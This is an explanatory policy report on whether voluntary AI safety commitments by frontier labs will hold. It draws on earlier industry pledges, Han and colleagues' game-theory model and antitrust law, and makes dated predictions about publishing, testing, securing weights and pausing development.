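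thezvi argued that the code considerably strengthened the companies' earlier commitments because it came with a means of enforcement. It may also have improved the frameworks that companies first promised at Seoul. The Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as American and European legal deadlines approached. Companies preparing for the EU's deforestation law behaved in much the same way. Anyone who credits the Seoul pledge with these later improvements would first have to separate its effect from that of the laws.

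## What does this record predict for AI safety commitments?

If AI companies behave like the companies that made the older pledges, they will keep publishing safety documents and testing their models, but none will stop development for long while a close rival continues. Aviation and nuclear power are more hopeful precedents, although their industry bodies worked alongside regulators and insurers that frontier AI mostly lacks.

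### The four conditions that matter most

A handful of companies build the most capable models, so six signatures cover much of the frontier, just as a few traders covered about 90% of Amazon soy. But an outsider can do more damage to an AI pledge than to a soy pledge. A soy trader outside the pact could buy only as much as its silos and ships could handle. A developer outside the Accord, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek or Mistral, can publish its model's weights, which lets anyone copy the model at almost no cost.

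Monitoring is much harder for AI because satellites could photograph soy fields whether or not the farmer agreed, but outsiders have no comparable way to see what happens inside an AI company. *Beyond Training* (2026), an analysis of how to govern models once they are in use, argues that some technical checks mean little unless a trusted third party certifies them. Companies that regulate only themselves have no such party, though a consortium could create one by accrediting laboratories or auditors. The Accord's outside auditors are a step in that direction if the companies give them enough access.

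A company that delays alone also falls behind its rivals. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes growing agreement among AI leaders that progress may soon have to slow, but that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". The length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete has been doubling roughly every four months, according to METR research cited in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026). If one company stopped for six months while a rival kept up that pace, the rival's models could by the end handle tasks about 2.8 times as long as at the start (2^(6/4)). Unlike the soy farmers, who had spare cleared land, a company that stops training its best model has no equally profitable alternative.

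Government support is uncertain. On the day the Accord was signed, President Trump said he would "never stifle the growth" of AI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The United States and China had agreed the week before to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump played down further cooperation because America was ahead. The US government therefore supports promises to monitor and audit, but could oppose a promise to slow down.

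### Predictions for four kinds of promise

The predictions below cover the six Accord companies until the end of 2027. The confidence levels are judgements based on the older pledges, since there are too few similar cases to calculate them.

| Promise | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a document | At least five of the six will still have a current safety framework online | 90% | Two or more withdraw theirs without a replacement |
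| Test models | At least four will publish severe-risk test results within a month of releasing each new flagship model | 75% | Three or more fail to do so |
| Secure weights | At most two will publish an outside auditor's finding that they met a named standard for protecting weights | 75% | Three or more publish one |
| Stop development | None will stop training its most capable models for three months because of its own safety threshold while a close rival continues, unless a government orders it | 85% | One confirmed stop of that kind |

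Publishing safety information takes little effort, and anyone can see when a company fails to do it. California and New York also require large developers to disclose such information, so compliance with a pledge to publish should stay high. Because of those laws, the pledge itself will probably add little.

Testing takes more work, but companies already need to know what their models can do before they sell them. The closest precedent is factory waste, where drug companies set real limits but measured the antibiotics after a river had diluted them. AI companies will probably run real tests too, but choose ones that rarely delay a release. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) points out that experts disagree more about what an AI test should measure than about what makes an aircraft airworthy, so outsiders will find it hard to object.

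Companies have their own reasons to protect weights, because a thief could sell what they spent billions to build. Rivals can also cooperate when it serves their interests. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google share information through the Frontier Model Forum to stop Chinese competitors from copying their models' abilities, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). But a company has less reason to pay for protection against harm that a thief might do to other people. The prediction concerns published findings because outsiders can't observe the security itself. RAND, a research organisation, has outlined an industry consortium that would certify companies' security, which could let them prove compliance without telling thieves how their defences work.

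A promise to stop development most resembles the promise to invest in antibiotics, which large companies abandoned because it cost too much. The best evidence that AI companies might keep such a promise is their recent behaviour. OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the Accord, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model". Short delays like this will probably continue, because they cost much less than a three-month stop and the company decides when they end. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

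Pressure from staff supports the same conclusion. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement on pacing AI. Fortune (2026) reported that it asked Washington to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but did not ask any company to slow down yet.

### How AI differs from forests and antibiotics

An AI company has more to lose from an accident than a drug company has from antibiotic resistance. Resistance builds up gradually and can't be traced to one manufacturer, but investigators can often trace a break-in by an AI agent to its developer. Customers may then leave, victims may sue and the government may suspend the model. These risks should make AI companies more willing to keep safety promises than the older record implies.

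Their exposure is limited, though, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay the full damages judgment-proof. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of an accident that would cause $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $5 billion, so it has a financial reason to spend at most a tenth of what preventing the accident is worth to everyone. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that young industries with many venture-funded start-ups tend to be overconfident about risk.

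The speed of AI development also makes AI pledges less likely to work. The forest pledges gave companies up to ten years, and British poultry producers had time to notice that their first plan was failing and change it. A test written for one generation of AI models may miss the dangers of the next.

Some mistakes may also be impossible to correct. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* gives the example of a Pennsylvania dam that collapsed in 1911, killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. People can learn from a disaster this way only if they are still able to act afterward. Nobody knows how likely AI is to cause a disaster that leaves them unable to, but the possibility makes trial and error a worse policy for AI than for soy.

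### What aviation and nuclear power suggest

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) compare AI with aviation and nuclear power, where they consider joint industry bodies to have been key to better safety. They draw four lessons from each industry, using regulatory documents, expert assessments, accident statistics and case histories. This evidence is good for explaining how the bodies worked but less good for showing how much they improved safety, because regulation and technology were changing too.

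American nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. INPO evaluates plants and shares lessons between them. It worked alongside the operators' shared insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and federal regulators who could shut a plant down. An insurer can charge a badly run company more or refuse to cover it, so a poor inspection can hurt the company financially.

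Aviation law requires people to report dangerous events even when nobody is hurt. Airlines, manufacturers and regulators share the reports, so one airline can fix a fault that another discovered. The state laws on AI cover some serious incidents, but near misses are more common than disasters, and the industry can learn from them with less harm.

The nuclear comparison supports AI pledges because one AI company's disaster could turn the public against its rivals too, just as an accident at any nuclear plant could turn the public against all of them. But AI companies compete directly, whereas American utilities in 1979 mostly had regional monopolies, so a utility that closed a plant for repairs did not lose customers to another member of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

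AI also lacks a comparable insurer. Trout proposes that governments require a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a specialised insurer they own jointly. Trout works for an AI insurance company, though it did not fund the research. Trout also describes how insurance can fail, since insurers sometimes underprice risk to win customers and insured companies have less reason to be careful.

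Aviation and nuclear power therefore show that industry bodies can help when someone else can punish the worst performers, but they are weak evidence that industry bodies help without that outside enforcement.

### When voluntary commitments beat regulation in theory

The most detailed argument for voluntary commitments comes from game theory. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models two companies racing for a large prize. Each can take precautions, or skip them and move *s* times as fast, but with a probability *p* of a disaster that wipes out its winnings.

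When the prize is large enough to outweigh ordinary costs and revenue, the average payoffs per round, as shares of the prize with the length of the race factored out, are roughly:

| | Rival is careful | Rival takes risks |
|---|---|---|
| Careful company | 1/2 | 0 |
| Risky company | (1 − p)s | (1 − p)s/2 |

Two careful companies do better than two risky ones if 1/2 is greater than (1 − p)s/2, which means

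p > 1 − 1/s

But a company that takes risks against a careful rival can win the whole prize. In the model, companies copy whichever strategy earns more, and they settle on being careful only if the careful row adds up to more than the risky row:

p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If skipping precautions makes a company 1.5 times as fast, these thresholds are about 33% and 78%. Between 33% and 78%, both companies would gain from being careful, but competition pushes them to take risks. Below 33%, both do better by taking risks, so in this model a rule that punishes all risk-taking makes them worse off.

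Han and colleagues then let the companies promise each other to be careful. A company that promises and then cheats is punished with a loss of speed, but one that openly refuses to promise is not punished. This avoids over-regulation below 33%. Between the thresholds, it also reduces risk-taking more than blanket punishment does when punishing is costly. This is because committed companies stop being careful when their rival refuses to commit, so a company that refuses has no careful rival to exploit.

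The result depends on punishment, and when punishing a rival was too burdensome, some companies in the model made the promise and then broke it. Joining the arrangement is voluntary, but it then becomes binding, unlike the Seoul commitments or the Accord. The main results also assume that there are only two companies and that each can find out whether the other kept its word.

The assumption that matters most for frontier AI is that a disaster costs only the company that took the risk. Suppose it also costs outsiders *h* times the value of the prize. By the same reasoning, risk-taking benefits society as a whole only if

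p < (1 − 1/s) ÷ (1 + h)

With *s* at 1.5 and *h* at 9, the threshold drops from 33% to about 3%. Between 3% and 33%, society would want the companies to be careful, but they would still prefer to take risks and would never promise anything. Unlike a voluntary system, a general rule would not leave them free to take those risks. The model is therefore a good argument for enforcing promises, but a poor one for relying on them where an accident would mostly hurt other people.

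### Do pledges lead to laws or delay them?

Wildeford argues that pledges help prepare for later laws. Early airlines adopted safety practices through their own associations, and those practices later became the basis of American aviation rules. When companies try a practice voluntarily, lawmakers can see whether it works before they require it of everyone.

Pledges can also affect lawsuits without any new law. To win a negligence case, a victim must show that a company failed to take reasonable care, and courts often look at what similar companies do. If most developers test their models for help with biological weapons, a company that skips the test will have more trouble defending itself. But when common practice is weak, a careless company can point out that its rivals do no more, though courts may still decide that the whole industry has been careless. And if promises raise the legal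 standard, companies have a reason to make vaguer ones.

The contrary view is that companies make modest promises to avoid strict laws. In experiments by Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, 2018), relatively modest environmental programmes by companies made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part, so the wide participation that makes an AI pledge more useful may also make it more likely to discourage a law.

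These experiments concerned environmental policy, and what people tell researchers may differ from how they vote or legislate. Other experiments found that an announced change in corporate practice can increase support for a law requiring it, depending on people's politics. Both findings can hold, since people may accept a law that copies the companies' promise while losing interest in a stricter one. A theoretical study, *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, concludes that self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

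The American state laws on AI fit this pattern because they made only the promise to disclose legally binding. Pledges therefore seem more likely to speed up laws on disclosure than laws on when to stop. This conclusion warrants moderate confidence at best, because legislators might have made the same choice without any pledge. A delay also matters more when the technology changes every few months.

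### Could competition law block a joint slowdown?

Competition authorities treated the soy and palm oil pacts as possible cartels, and a joint AI pause faces the same problem. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but condemn some kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead argues that a court could condemn a joint pause outright too, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products.

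The antitrust risk of a coordinated pause depends on how companies arrange it. Felstead discusses a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett under which a developer stops work on a model that fails a safety test, and other developers then pause work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement to prosecute, but rivals may not follow. Separate contracts with a shared auditor would be easier to defend than a formal pact, which is the riskiest option because the commitments, notifications and penalties that would make it work are also evidence of an agreement.

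Safety may not be a sufficient defence to an antitrust claim. Engineers once argued before the US Supreme Court that competitive bidding would endanger the public, but the court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous. A court might treat catastrophic AI risks differently, but a company would need years of litigation to find out and could owe triple damages if it lost.

A lawsuit already claims that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, a request the administration described as building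 barriers against competitors. Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and exemptions at once, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the exemption request a "ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

Their suspicion is reasonable, because a pause could also protect today's leaders from challengers. Most of the competition experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the authorities would help. One noted that industries have often used safety to justify standards that restrict competition.

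Felstead's earlier article, *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (2026), described several kinds of legal protection. The later article added a legal duty to stop.

| Proposal | What it would do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | The Justice Department tells companies how it views a specific plan | State prosecutors and private plaintiffs could still sue |
| New guidelines | The Justice Department and FTC explain which safety work they consider acceptable | The agencies can withdraw them, as they did with earlier guidelines in 2024 |
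| Wider research-cooperation law | Courts would weigh the benefits of time-limited safety pauses and award only actual damages | Needs Congress |
| Exemption for sharing safety information | Companies could exchange warnings, as a 2015 law allows for cyber threats | Needs Congress and would not cover a pause |
| Legal duty to stop at set danger thresholds | Companies would be obeying a law, so they would need no agreement | Needs Congress to choose the thresholds |

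Competition law is a much smaller obstacle to testing and sharing information. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's public models in 2025. Evan Miller, a lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over an exemption suggests. The legal risk is greatest for a joint promise to stop, which is also the one companies are least likely to keep.

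### Design features with evidence behind them

The strength ratings show how well the evidence supports each feature for AI, so even a good forest study is weaker evidence here than it was for soy.

| Feature | Main evidence | Strength for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Outside monitors with access to the company, who publish what they find | The soy pact had a detectable effect only where someone monitored farms or the government had registered them | Moderate: the best causal evidence, but from a setting where satellites did much of the work |
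| Specific actions with dates | Drug companies met their dated promises on waste limits and retreated from vague ones on research | Moderate for compliance, weak for effect, because the dated promises were also cheaper |
| Penalties for the company that made the promise | Stricter voluntary programmes achieved more on average, and commitments in Han and colleagues' model needed punishment to work | Moderate |
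| Participation by all close rivals | Traders in the soy pact bought most of the local crop, but high coverage did not produce a detectable effect in palm oil | Weak to moderate |
| Shared reports of accidents and near misses | Aviation and nuclear power | Weak to moderate: long experience, but little evidence that isolates the effect |
| Compulsory insurance through a shared insurer | Nuclear power and economic theory | Weak |
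| Legal cover before a joint slowdown begins | Competition authorities acted against both the soy and palm oil pacts | Moderate that the obstacle is real, weak on which remedy would work |

Full participation and firm penalties would make a joint slowdown look more like a cartel. Publishing an auditor's findings has no such drawback, as long as the auditor leaves out details that would help thieves. The Accord already requires an auditor, so the companies could agree to publish the findings without waiting for Congress.
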